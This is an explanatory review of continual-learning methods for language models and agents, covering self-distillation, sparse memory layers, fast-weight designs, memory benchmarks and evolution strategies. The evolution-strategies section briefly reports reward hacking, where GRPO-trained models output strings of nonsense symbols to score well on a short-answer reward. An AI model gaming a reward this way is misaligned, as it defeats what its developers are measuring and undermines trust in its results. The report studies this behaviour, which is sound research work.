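Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and for many tasks a developer has only examples of good work. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, found a way to get on-policy data from examples. Their method uses the fact that a language model can often do a task once it has an example in its context window, even if it fails without one. Two copies of the same model work together:

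1. The student copy answers a question without help.
2. The teacher copy receives the same question with an expert's answer added to its context window.
3. At each token of the student's answer, a program compares the probabilities that the two copies give to every possible next token.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The student practises on its own answers, including its mistakes, and is corrected by a teacher model that already resembles it. On the tool task, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters chose correctly 42% of the time without help and 100% of the time when it could see the expert's answer. The teacher diverged from the original model by 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after supervised fine-tuning. The teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's. When Shenfeld and colleagues used the original frozen model as the teacher instead,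 the student learned less, and when they used the student's latest weights, training became unstable.

The table gives accuracy on each new task, followed by the average on the six tests of older abilities, in percent.

| | Chemistry: new / old | Tools: new / old | Medicine: new / old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
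| Supervised fine-tuning, then repair | 66.0 / 60.2 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
| Self-distillation | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

The repair stage, which trains the model towards its original behaviour on general prompts, recovered part of what supervised fine-tuning had damaged. Self-distillation had lost at most one point before any repair. When one model learned all three skills in sequence, self-distillation preserved each of them, while supervised fine-tuning lost each skill soon after training on the next one began.

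Self-distillation can also add facts. Shenfeld and colleagues trained the model on questions about natural disasters of 2025, which happened after its original training data ended. The model got every detail right on 89% of test questions after self-distillation, against 80% after supervised fine-tuning. On questions that used the facts indirectly, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, the scores were 98% and 80%. A frozen model with the right article in its context window scored 91% and 100% on the same two tests, so for plain facts, updating the weights was no more accurate than supplying the article.

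It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from on-policy practice and how much from a good teacher. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on the tool task by training a student on a fixed set of the teacher's answers. The student did better than with ordinary supervised fine-tuning but worse than with the full method. *RL's Razor*, by contrast, found that imitating the outputs of a model already trained by reinforcement learning gave as good a trade-off as reinforcement learning itself. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), a theoretical study, finds little difference between self-distillation and supervised fine-tuning on a single task. If that is right, the gains of four to seven points on new tasks in the table still need an explanation.

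Self-distillation takes about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. Its results also depend on how well the model learns from an example in its context window. On the chemistry task, it scored below supervised fine-tuning at 3 billion parameters, but four points above it at 7 billion and seven points above it at 14 billion. It has trouble making large changes to behaviour, such as getting a model to write out its reasoning for the first time. The student can also pick up odd habits from the teacher, such as beginning an answer with "Based on the text..." when there is no text. The more serious limit for products that learn from users is that Shenfeld and colleagues used expert answers and left noisy material, such as user conversations, to future work.

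### Sparse memory fine-tuning

A network could also avoid overlap by storing each new fact in weights that few other inputs use. The early remedies worked on whole networks, but Lin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, replaced just one layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter language model with a memory of a million slots. For each token, the layer runs four parallel searches, retrieves the 32 best-matching slots from each, and combines their contents.

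Updating every slot that a new text uses still causes forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. The method therefore scores each slot with a formula that search engines use to find a document's distinctive words:

score = (slot's share of all lookups in this batch) × ln((N + 1) / (n + 1))

N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, here 1,000, and n is the number of those batches that used the slot. A slot with 1% of the lookups that was used in only 9 of the 1,000 batches scores 0.01 × ln(1,001 / 10), or about 0.046. A slot used in all 1,000 scores zero, however heavily the new text uses it. Training changes only the highest-scoring slots (500 in the main experiment) and leaves the rest of the model frozen.

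The model then learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another. Its score on a separate set of general-knowledge questions fell by 11% with sparse memory, 71% with LoRA and 89% with full fine-tuning, though the other two methods learned no more of the new facts than sparse memory did. In another experiment, on 1,824 Wikipedia passages, all three methods learned equally well and sparse memory again forgot least. The main comparison gave each method the optimiser (the rule for turning gradients into weight changes) that suited it best. Sparse memory still forgot less when all three used the same optimiser, so the choice of optimiser doesn't explain the result.

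Most existing models have no such memory layer. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, added three to an already trained Qwen model with half a billion parameters. This damaged the model at first, and it needed a round of general training to recover. After that it learned new trivia quickly and forgot little, whereas full fine-tuning made it worse at mathematics problems. The comparison is weaker than Lin and colleagues' because the fully fine-tuned model also learned little of the new material in the time allowed. A different formula for choosing slots helped on one set of questions and hurt on another.

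Both studies tested factual questions. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that looking up a document already works well for these, but they hope the method will let agents improve at coding or reasoning, where there is often no document to look up. A fact in their experiments typically involved 100 to 500 slots, and it is still unknown whether a skill such as debugging can fit into a similarly small part of a model.

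### Fast and slow weights

All the methods described so far treat training as a separate stage, after which the weights are fixed again. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) describes a design from Google in which a small part of the model keeps training while the model reads. The main part uses attention, which relates each token to others in the context window, but only over a limited stretch of text. The part that keeps training is a memory module, a small neural network that stores information from earlier text in its weights. The other weights stay fixed during use.

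The module turns each piece of text into a key and a value, and trains itself to produce the value when given the key. Suppose the memory is a single weight M, starting at 0, and the text pairs the key 1 with the value 4. The loss is (M − 4)² and the gradient is −8, so a step of 0.25 takes M to 2. If the same pair appears again, the gradient is only −4 and M moves to 3. The researchers call the size of the gradient "surprise": the less the memory expected something, the more it changes. The full rule has two more parts:

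S = η × previous S − θ × gradient

new M = (1 − α) × M + S

The first line carries over some of the earlier surprise, so the memory also stores what comes just after a surprising passage. In the second line, α frees up space by making old contents fade. The model sets η, θ and α separately for each token, so it can clear the memory when the subject changes.

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni built models of 170 million to 760 million parameters. At the largest size, the best versions averaged 52.5% on eight tests of language and common sense. A standard design without the memory scored 48.6%, and the best rival that also combined attention with a compressed memory scored 51.4%. The advantage was much larger in long texts. On the hardest test of finding one detail in 16,000 tokens of distracting material, one version succeeded 95% of the time, while three rival designs with compressed memories scored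 zero. The researchers report that the design also works on texts of more than 2 million tokens.

These experiments measure how well a model remembers the text it is given, not whether it can learn a series of skills over months and keep them all. Other researchers have also had trouble checking the results. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an attempt to rebuild the model, reports that the original paper came without code and left several design choices unclear.

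In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) extend the idea from one fast memory to memories that update at a range of speeds. They argue that in a standard language model, attention adapts to every new token while most of the other weights never change after training. This leaves the model with no memory between its current context and its training, and they compare it to a person who can no longer form long-term memories. Their model, Hope, has blocks of weights that update at different rates. A fast block might change every few dozen tokens and a slow one every few million. Fast blocks adapt quickly but soon lose what they store, while slow ones keep it for longer. The model can partly recover what a fast block loses if a slower one still holds it. Hope also learns part of its own update rule.

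Behrouz and colleagues tested Hope on learning new languages, adding new categories to a classifier and answering questions about unfamiliar documents, and report promising results. Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, was not persuaded it was a breakthrough. "They're probably just making the model forget a little bit less," Liu told Transformer. In Liu's view, a system that learned as people do would gather its own training data from new experiences and work out for itself what problem it was trying to solve. Hope, like the other methods here, learns from data that people have prepared. Liu also warned that a model with several learning systems running at once is hard to control, because it is difficult to tell which one caused a problem.

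Ali Behrouz, the lead author, was also cautious and doubted that the design would be enough for continual learning. The roboticist Chris Paxton noted that Hope was small and thought it was still far from being usable on anything but toy tasks. It had between 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters, compared with an estimated trillion for Gemini 3 Pro, Google's leading model at the time. The evidence on scale is better for self-distillation, because its advantage grew with each larger model, but the largest of those had 14 billion parameters.

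## How much can a system improve while its weights stay fixed?

An agent with a frozen model learns through the text in the model's context window, which is known as in-context learning. Agents change that text in four main ways:

- They keep the full record of earlier tasks in a long context window.
- They write notes to external memory. A program later finds the notes most relevant to a new task and adds them to the context window.
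- They save skill files, which hold instructions or code for one type of task.
- They edit their own standing instructions. A method called GEPA proposes new versions of the instructions, scores them on sample tasks and keeps the best. Another, ACE, maintains a playbook of lessons and revises it after each task.

### One lesson, from failure to reuse

Suppose a household robot told to wash the plates spends all its time looking for a dishwasher that doesn't exist. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) describes how an early method called Reflexion handles this kind of failure. A language model reviews the attempt and writes a note, "there is no dishwasher in kitchen", which goes into the context window on later attempts. The robot can then go straight to the sink. Another early agent, described in *CLIN* (2023), wrote its notes as statements of cause and effect and also recorded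 actions that had not helped.

The agent may write down the wrong lesson. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that forecast furniture sales and received one overall score each year. After scoring 0.945 out of 1, the agent decided it had overestimated sales of a bed in New York and forecast flat sales of about 230 a year. Its score fell to 0.936. The agent then decided it had underestimated sales of the same bed and forecast growth from 321 to 580 a year. A single score for 75 forecasts can't show which of them were wrong, or in which direction.

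An agent can also retrieve a correct lesson for a task it doesn't fit, as it would if it used the dishwasher note in a different kitchen. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) measured this with a coding agent that repaired several families of bugs. When the agent retrieved only lessons from the same family of bugs, its average score rose from 0.713 to 0.816, even though the stored lessons were the same. In a larger set of runs, an agent that used one memory for everything did slightly worse than an agent that never updated its memory.

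An agent can fail to use a relevant note it already has. In another of Asawa and colleagues' examples, an agent estimated survival rates for 36 groups of patients from a series of medical studies that each measured different things. Earlier studies had given it evidence on many of the groups that the 15th study didn't cover. But it decided that 28 groups belonged to some other set of studies and gave them all the same estimate. It scored 0.005 points, when the highest possible score averaged 0.162.

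Lessons also go out of date, as a note about washing dishes by hand would when someone installs a dishwasher. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* observed in 2023 that researchers had mostly studied how agents add to memory and neglected how they change or delete what is there. Changing and deleting notes matters more as memory fills up. *MemGuard* (2026) tested a method for managing stored notes on 2,294 software issues in date order, with room for 384 notes. The agent solved no more of the first fifth of the issues than it did with an existing memory method, but its success rate on the last fifth was 5.9 percentage points higher.

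### Measuring the gain from experience

A note that helps an agent with one task is weak evidence of learning. Under the stricter standard in *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), the improvement should last despite delays and distractions, the agent should be able to revise it when the world changes, and it should carry over to tasks the agent hasn't seen.

Continual Learning Bench tests for this with 301 tasks in six sequences. Each sequence has a hidden structure that an agent can discover only through experience. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. After 20 questions the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned is now wrong. A correct answer earns 1 point, minus 1/15 of a point for each exploratory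 query.

A strong model may score well on such tasks without learning anything. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with a reset before every task, and calculate

gain = (average reward with experience − average reward with resets) / (maximum reward − average reward with resets)

Suppose an agent needs three exploratory queries for a question when it starts from scratch, and one when it remembers the table names. Remembering raises its reward from 0.8 to 0.93, which is 0.13/0.2, or about 67%, of the possible gain. The measured gains were smaller. Claude Code, the best system on the database, earned 22 of a possible 40 points with experience and 8 with resets, a gain of 44%.

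The next table shows the average gain over all six sequences for ten of the twelve systems tested. It gives figures from both the June 2026 paper and the late-November leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*. Snorkel AI, a data company, helped build the test. "Full context" means the system kept everything in the context window. The notepad is a page of notes that the model rewrites as it works, and Mem0 extracts and retrieves memories automatically.

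| System and model | Gain, June (%) | Gain, November (%) | Cost of one run ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 | 24.1 | 30 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 | 24.1 | 39 |
| Mem0, GPT-5.4 | 20.2 | 22.4 | 18 |
| Full context, GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 18.9 | 18 |
| Full context, Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 50 |
| Notepad, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 32 |
| Full context, Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4 | 15.5 | 8 |
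| ACE, GPT-5.4 | 8.6 | 7.7 | 63 |
| Notepad, GPT-5.4 | 7.8 | 15.6 | 14 |
| Full context, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 | 3.6 | 15 |

The table supports the claim that elaborate memory systems are not reliably better than plain context, but not Asawa and colleagues' stronger conclusion that plain context beats them. ACE cost the most and gained little, but Mem0 did at least as well as full context with the same model. The margins of error are also wide. In June, they were 6 points either way for Mem0 and 9 for full context with GPT-5.4.

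The averages hide large differences between tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the notepad had the highest gain of any system in sales forecasting, where the agent could also save its data and programs from year to year. The same notepad hurt performance in poker, where the system won 115 big blinds (a standard betting unit) with its notes and 317 without them over 120 hands against opponents with fixed habits.

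It is unclear why plain context did so well. In a talk on *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa (2026) suggested that an agent may become too confident in what it has already written to a file, and so find it harder to change course. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) also cautions that the test sequences may be too short to expose the limits of keeping everything in context. The longest has 120 tasks, while an agent at work might handle thousands.

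### When earlier work is worth remembering

Memory can help only if later tasks have something in common with earlier ones. Asawa gives the example of a mathematics competition, where solving the first problem helps little with the second. A test made of such problems would show almost no learning, however good the system's memory.

*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested memory designs for agents on tasks in coding, research and language reasoning. It compared ordinary task sequences with controlled ones, built so that later tasks could reuse solutions, evidence or working methods from earlier tasks. The ordinary sequences barely separated good memory designs from bad ones, while the controlled sequences showed much more clearly which designs helped an agent learn. On the ordinary sequences, and on tasks kept apart from the learning sequence, memory often helped little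 and sometimes made the agent worse.

Other tests fit this pattern. *SCLATE* (2026) tested ten models over 346 rounds of work in which rules from earlier sessions remained useful. Every model did better with any form of memory than with none. But adding a separate memory system to an agent that already had its own notes lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) gives agents five sequences of 100 related tasks and lets them write and edit skill files after each task. Working through the tasks in order generally helped, though the size of the gain varied widely between models and subjects. *AdMem* (2026) found that stored procedures often did harm when tasks were more mixed, because lessons from one task confused the agent on another.

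An agent that works on one codebase for a year is close to the favourable case. A general assistant that moves from tax forms to travel plans is closer to the unfavourable case and needs a good way to decide which lessons apply.

### Edited text against updated weights

None of these tests includes a system that updates its weights. Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, compared both approaches on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They tested eight methods:

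- GEPA and ACE, which edit text
- ordinary supervised fine-tuning and a form of self-distillation in which the teacher is the model from the previous stage
- two methods that learn from scored attempts, GRPO (a common form of reinforcement learning) and SDPO (which learns from pairs of better and worse answers)
- two methods that compress earlier material into a small set of trained numbers or temporary weight changes

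The first test moved the model through three unrelated subjects: software tool use, questions about company finances, and biology. GEPA improved by almost 40% on finance while training on it, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. Self-distillation was the only method that finished at or above its starting score in all three subjects.

GEPA's loss resembles the catastrophic forgetting in the two-weight model, but here the stages shared a single set of instructions, and each stage rewrote the previous stage's text. An agent could avoid this by keeping separate instructions for each subject, much as Cheng and colleagues did with lessons. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using one shared prompt than against external memory in general.

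The second test used facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. A good learner would update those facts and leave the rest alone. GEPA learned the most new facts, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Self-distillation's score on unchanged facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15. Much of this damage seems to have come from the data, because many of the "changes" were only formatting edits. When Harrington and colleagues removed those edits and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, self-distillation no longer lowered the score on unchanged facts, but it didn't learn the new ones either. GRPO and SDPO learned some, reaching about 0.22 on the last set, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model.

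In the test of gradual change, the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020 and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. Both text-editing methods got worse at predicting later years, and so did GRPO, because share prices are a noisy reward. After self-distillation, accuracy on later years rose to about 62%. This is weak evidence because each year had only 50 test reports, so chance alone would typically move a year's score by about 7 percentage points.

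The last test used chains of tasks in which the agent's earlier actions set the starting point for later ones. In a copy of Gmail, for example, the agent had to create a label, rename it and then apply it to an email. An ACE playbook raised success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5% for a model with 32 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning raised it from zero to 40% for a model with 8 billion parameters. These results can't be compared directly, because the models differed and the smaller one learned from a stronger agent's successful attempts. Both methods helped at every chain length, but success on ten-step chains was still close to zero.

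Harrington and colleagues conclude that editing prompts is not enough in most of these settings. That holds for the 8-billion-parameter model they tested, but the models in commercial agents are much stronger, and a method that works through text depends on how well the model uses text. No method of updating weights was best in every setting. Self-distillation was best at accumulating skills but poor at replacing facts, while GRPO was good with facts but poor with noisy rewards.

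### Are weight updates necessary?

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI, argues that models need to be able to learn by changing their weights, and that today's models can't. He compares learning through notes to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written instructions. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Richard Sutton also see this kind of learning as a missing ability. Sutton and Khurram Javed add that the world is far larger than any model, so no amount of training beforehand can prepare a fixed model for everything it will encounter.

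Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects larger models, longer context and better memory to achieve most of what continual learning is meant to achieve. In his view, a system given enough of the right context will behave as if it had learned. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, partly agrees.

Patel's argument is about skills more than facts. Text works well for facts, as Shenfeld and colleagues found when they gave a frozen model the right article. Poker is more like playing the saxophone, since a player has to turn observations about an opponent into many small decisions. Claude Code, the best system at poker, won 343 big blinds when it kept its experience and 285 when it was reset, while an expert who knew each opponent's strategy would have won about 1,139. The gain from experience is small, which fits Patel's view. But no one has run the test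 on a system that updates its weights, so the result doesn't show that training would have done better.

There is also a theoretical case for training. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) argue that when new tasks combine familiar parts in new ways, a system that retrieves past cases needs far more experience than one that learns the underlying rules in its weights. Suppose a job involves any of 20 file formats and any of 20 kinds of report. A system that learns each part might need 40 lessons, whereas one that needs a matching case for every combination could need 400. The proof assumes a limit on how accurately the model can work from its context. If the model could reliably combine a note about the format with another about the report, the gap would be much smaller. Xu and colleagues also accept that external memory is often better for information that changes, or that people need to inspect or delete.

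Sutton and Javed's point is a strong argument against a system that never changes, but a weaker one for updating its weights. An external memory can also hold what the original training missed, and unlike a fixed set of weights, it can keep growing. Their argument is stronger when applied to how the system uses its memory, because a frozen model can gather new notes for years, but its ability to interpret them does not change after release.

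Lambert's view implies that stronger models should gain more from the same experience, but in Continual Learning Bench they did not. With full context, Claude Opus 4.7 gained less than the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained much less than the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. These are only two pairs of models from one period, so they don't rule out a benefit from scale. The good results for plain context support Lambert's view, but the best system achieved only 24% of the possible gain. The maximum may be unattainable, because on the database it requires answering every question correctly without exploring. Snorkel AI is still working on human scores for some of the tasks, and without them it is hard to judge how poor the 24% result is.

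The comparisons show that today's agents make poor use of their experience, which counts against the view that context and memory are nearly sufficient. But they don't show that updating a leading model's weights would fix this problem, so the central question remains open.

### The forecast for 2026

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, forecast that continual learning would be satisfactorily solved in 2026. As of early December, published results do not support this forecast.

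The most recent large test is *Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026), which has 120 professional tasks with five levels each. An agent must pass one level to unlock the next, and later levels draw on files, methods and preferences from earlier ones. All 17 systems tested kept their weights fixed. The best, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. An agent that failed a level received feedback and could try once more, which raised the typical system's score by only 5.3 percentage points.

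These figures are indirect evidence because the exam doesn't compare each system with a copy that forgets everything between levels. An agent may fail because it didn't learn or because the work was too hard. The exam's developers place current products such as Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, near the bottom of a five-tier scale of learning ability. Rules set by people largely determine how memory works in these products, though the agents have begun to choose what to keep. The third tier requires an agent to adapt its way of learning to unfamiliar fields, and the highest requires it to set its own research goals.

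Newer models might do better. Snorkel AI's late-November page lists results for Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on other tests, but its continual learning leaderboard includes no models newer than Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Researchers are also still working out what to measure. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (November 2026) introduces a test of whether agents get better at machine-learning research from one project to the next.

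A satisfactory solution should at least let an agent build on its experience reliably, and agents often failed to do this in the tests. By a more generous standard, Douglas could point to products that already learn, such as coding agents that keep notes or Cursor's Composer, which is updated frequently. Asawa expects better use of context and memory to bring one or two more years of progress, but thinks that learning in the weights will matter more in the long run. Asawa also suspects that developers may have to train models from scratch to be good learners, because the usual approach of adding continual learning to a finished model assumes that the model's weights are still suited to learning.

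## How do evolutionary and open-ended search improve AI systems?

Evolutionary search, of which GEPA's editing of an agent's instructions is a simple case, repeats a loop of four steps:

1. Variation: copy an existing version and change it, for example by adding random noise to its weights or asking a language model to edit its code.
2. Scoring: test each variant on the task.
3. Selection: choose which versions will be the parents of the next ones.
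4. Inheritance: start the next variants from those parents, so that they keep the earlier changes.

Inheritance makes the search much faster than guessing. Suppose a program needs five particular changes, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of appearing in a new variant. A search that starts over each time has to find all five at once, which takes 10 billion tries on average. A search that keeps each change as it appears takes at most 500 tries on average, if each change raises the score on its own.

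### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies apply the loop to a network's weights. They don't pick a single winner. They combine all the variants, and those that scored well have more influence on the result. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the gradient of the score as

(1/σ) × E[F(θ + σε) × ε]

- θ is the current list of weights.
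- ε is a list of random numbers, one per weight, from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
- σ is the size of the noise, so θ + σε is one variant.
- F is the score that the variant earns.
- E is the average over many draws of ε.

The algorithm then moves the weights a small step along this estimate, which raises the score. Strictly, the formula gives the slope of the average score over nearby weights, so it works even when answers are scored only as right or wrong.

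We can work through the arithmetic using Task B in the two-weight model, where the weights start at (1, 1), only w₁ affects the answer, and the right answer is 3. Suppose the score is −(w₁ − 3)², σ = 0.1, and, for simplicity, each noise value is either 1 or −1.

| Noise ε | Variant | Score | Score × ε / σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1.1, 1.1) | −3.61 | (−36.1, −36.1) |
| (−1, −1) | (0.9, 0.9) | −4.41 | (44.1, 44.1) |
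| (1, −1) | (1.1, 0.9) | −3.61 | (−36.1, 36.1) |
| (−1, 1) | (0.9, 1.1) | −4.41 | (44.1, −44.1) |

Averaging the last column gives the exact gradient, (4, 0), without calculating a derivative. But the first two variants average (4, 4). A step of 0.25 along that estimate would move w₂ from 1 to 2, even though w₂ has no effect on task B. The model would then output 4 on task A instead of the correct 2. With too few variants, weights that don't affect the new task drift at random, which can damage old skills that depend on them.

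Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used the method to train a simulated humanoid to walk in under ten minutes on 1,440 processors. Each processor had the random seeds that generated the others' noise, so it only had to send them a single number, its variant's score. On most Atari games, the method needed 3 to 10 times as much data as an established reinforcement learning method to reach the same level, but it used about a third as much computation for a given amount of data.

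Evolution strategies have an advantage over reinforcement learning on long tasks. Reinforcement learning usually explores by varying each action, so the noise in its gradient estimate grows with the number of actions. An evolution strategy varies the weights once and uses that variant for the whole task, so a longer task doesn't add noise in the same way.

### Evolving the weights of a language model

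*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used evolution strategies to tune all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion parameters, a scale at which researchers had long assumed the method could not work. It needed only 30 variants per update, whereas earlier studies had used 10,000 or more for networks with at most a few million parameters. The main task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Evolution strategies beat the best of several reinforcement learning methods on all seven models, by 0.9 to 16.7 percentage points. The largest gap was on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 10.0% before training, 43.8% with reinforcement learning and 60.5% with evolution strategies.

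Part of that advantage may come from weak reinforcement learning baselines. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, ran the same comparison on four tasks and two small models, and GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight cases. Most gaps were about 4 points or less. The exception was Countdown on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, where GRPO scored 37.6% and evolution strategies 15.2%. On the same model and task, Qiu and colleagues had obtained 16.8% with evolution strategies but no more than 14.9% with any form of reinforcement learning. The two studies therefore got similar scores for evolution strategies on this task and model, but very different scores for reinforcement learning.

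Qiu and colleagues also rewarded a model for short answers. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced strings of nonsense symbols, which are short but useless. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. A strong enough penalty for moving away from the original model prevented it. Models trained with evolution strategies never hacked the reward, even without this penalty. The suggested reason is that evolution strategies favour weights that still score well after small changes, and a trick that depends on one precise setting of the weights rarely survives such changes. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from a single task with an easily gamed reward.

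Forgetting is a more serious problem for systems meant to keep learning. Abdi and colleagues found that training on Countdown with evolution strategies lowered a model's score on an older test of common sense by about 10% from its peak, while GRPO left it stable. The new skill levelled off after about 200 updates but the old one kept declining, so stopping training at that point would have avoided most of the loss.

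Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, traced the drift to the mechanism in the two-weight example. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on four tasks in turn. Evolution strategies moved the weights about 90 to 100 times as far as GRPO did, and most of that movement behaved like a random walk in directions that made no difference to the task. The square of the distance grows as

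α² × d × T / N

where α is the step size, d the number of weights, T the number of updates and N the number of variants. Doubling the number of variants halves it. General knowledge fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose slightly with GRPO, though on a test of following instructions evolution strategies gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3.

How far a model's weights move doesn't by itself determine how much it forgets, as *RL's Razor* had found for other methods. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, show that a small share of larger weight changes accounts for the gains, while the many small ones contribute little. With suitable settings, their models kept most of their other abilities. They attribute the earlier forgetting to overfitting on small training sets, and both Abdi's and Hoy's groups did use only 200 examples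 per task. Hoy and colleagues also found that performance on earlier tasks stayed fairly stable with 100 updates per task but not with 300. Careful training thus seems able to reduce forgetting, but GRPO seems to largely avoid it without the same care.

Ba and colleagues found that GRPO improved models more than evolution strategies did when a model had one attempt at each question. With 16 or 32 attempts, however, models tuned with evolution strategies were more likely to get at least one right. GRPO concentrates a model on a few kinds of answer, which is a disadvantage in a search that samples many candidates and needs variety among them.

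The method is also becoming more efficient. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) builds the noise for each large grid of weights from two thin grids, much as LoRA builds adapters. Although each variant can change the weights only in a restricted way, the sum of many variants is not restricted. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculate in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that, under simplifying assumptions, even the thinnest grids add only 0.098% to the sampling noise in a layer 4,096 units wide. They tested their own faster version on models of up to 14 billion parameters.

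### Why keeping only the best variant can fail

Suppose a coding agent solves 20 of 100 tasks. One of its children has a new tool for searching a project's files, but uses it poorly and solves only 18. A search that keeps only the best agent discards this child, even though a grandchild that learned to use the tool well would have solved 35. The search will keep trying small changes to the original agent and may never reach 35, because that would require first keeping an agent with a lower score.

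An archive stores earlier variants so that the search can return to them. The difficulty is deciding which variants to store and which to use as parents.

Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed, ignores the task score and rewards behaviour unlike any in an archive of earlier behaviours. An agent's novelty is its average distance to the nearest behaviours in the archive. Suppose the search describes each agent by the number of files it opens and the number of tests it runs, the archive holds (2, 1), (3, 1) and (2, 2), and novelty is averaged over the two nearest. A new agent at (3, 2) has a novelty of 1. An agent at (9, 6) has a novelty of about 7.9, so it becomes a parent even if it solves fewer tasks. Novelty alone can also reward useless behaviour, since an agent that opens 10,000 files for no reason would score even higher.

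MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, combines novelty with quality. The designer chooses a few features and divides their possible values into a grid, and the search keeps the best variant in each cell. If one feature is whether an agent has a file-search tool, the 18-point child enters an empty cell and no longer competes with its 20-point parent. When the grandchild scores 35, it replaces the child, and the parent keeps its own cell. Searches in which agents evolve their own code also keep archives, so that a low-scoring variant can survive long enough to lead to a better one.

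This protection slows the search. Suppose an archive holds ten agents and the search picks parents at random. If one in 20 children of the 18-point agent makes the crucial improvement, it takes an average of 200 new agents to find the one that scores 35. Choosing high-scoring parents more often reduces work on weak branches but brings back the original problem. *Lineage-Aware Search Control for LLM-Based Evolutionary Factor Mining* (2026) warns that selection by score can let a few branches take over the search. A common compromise is to run several populations, known as islands, that evolve separately and occasionally exchange members.

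Some problems don't need an archive. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new records for fitting circles into a shape, for a total of $28. The system keeps only the best program so far and asks a language model for one improvement at a time. However, the starting program already tries many different arrangements of circles on each run, so it provides some of the variety that an archive would.

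### A test for open-endedness

An archive widens the search, but the search can still run out of new things to find. Hughes and colleagues give a formal test of whether it does. An observer studies the first t things a system produces and predicts a later one, number T. The observer's error is ℓ(t, T), and E is its average. The system must meet two conditions:

- Novelty: for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
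- Learnability: for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Suppose an engineering student studies the first 10 designs from a system that designs aircraft, then tries to predict later ones. If the student's prediction error is 5 on design 30 and 8 on design 50, the designs are becoming harder to predict, as novelty requires. If studying the first 20 designs instead lowers the error on design 50 from 8 to 6, the student is learning from the earlier designs, as learnability requires.

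The two conditions together rule out randomness. A television showing static is learnable at first, because the observer can work out the distribution of the dots, but then it offers nothing new. A television that keeps jumping to arbitrary channels continues to surprise the observer, but the earlier channels don't help predict the next one.

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, meets Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, which requires a system's outputs to be both novel and learnable to an observer. Its outputs are successive versions of its own strategy. They are novel because they win with moves that professionals would rarely play, and learnable because people who study its play can improve their results against it. A language model trained on a fixed dataset doesn't meet the definition, because an observer who has learned the patterns in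 that dataset will eventually find nothing new in the model's output. The model may still seem open-ended to a person, who can't remember the whole dataset. Hughes and colleagues accept that the argument weakens if the model is retrained on new data, or if its context keeps bringing in new material and something outside the model checks the results.

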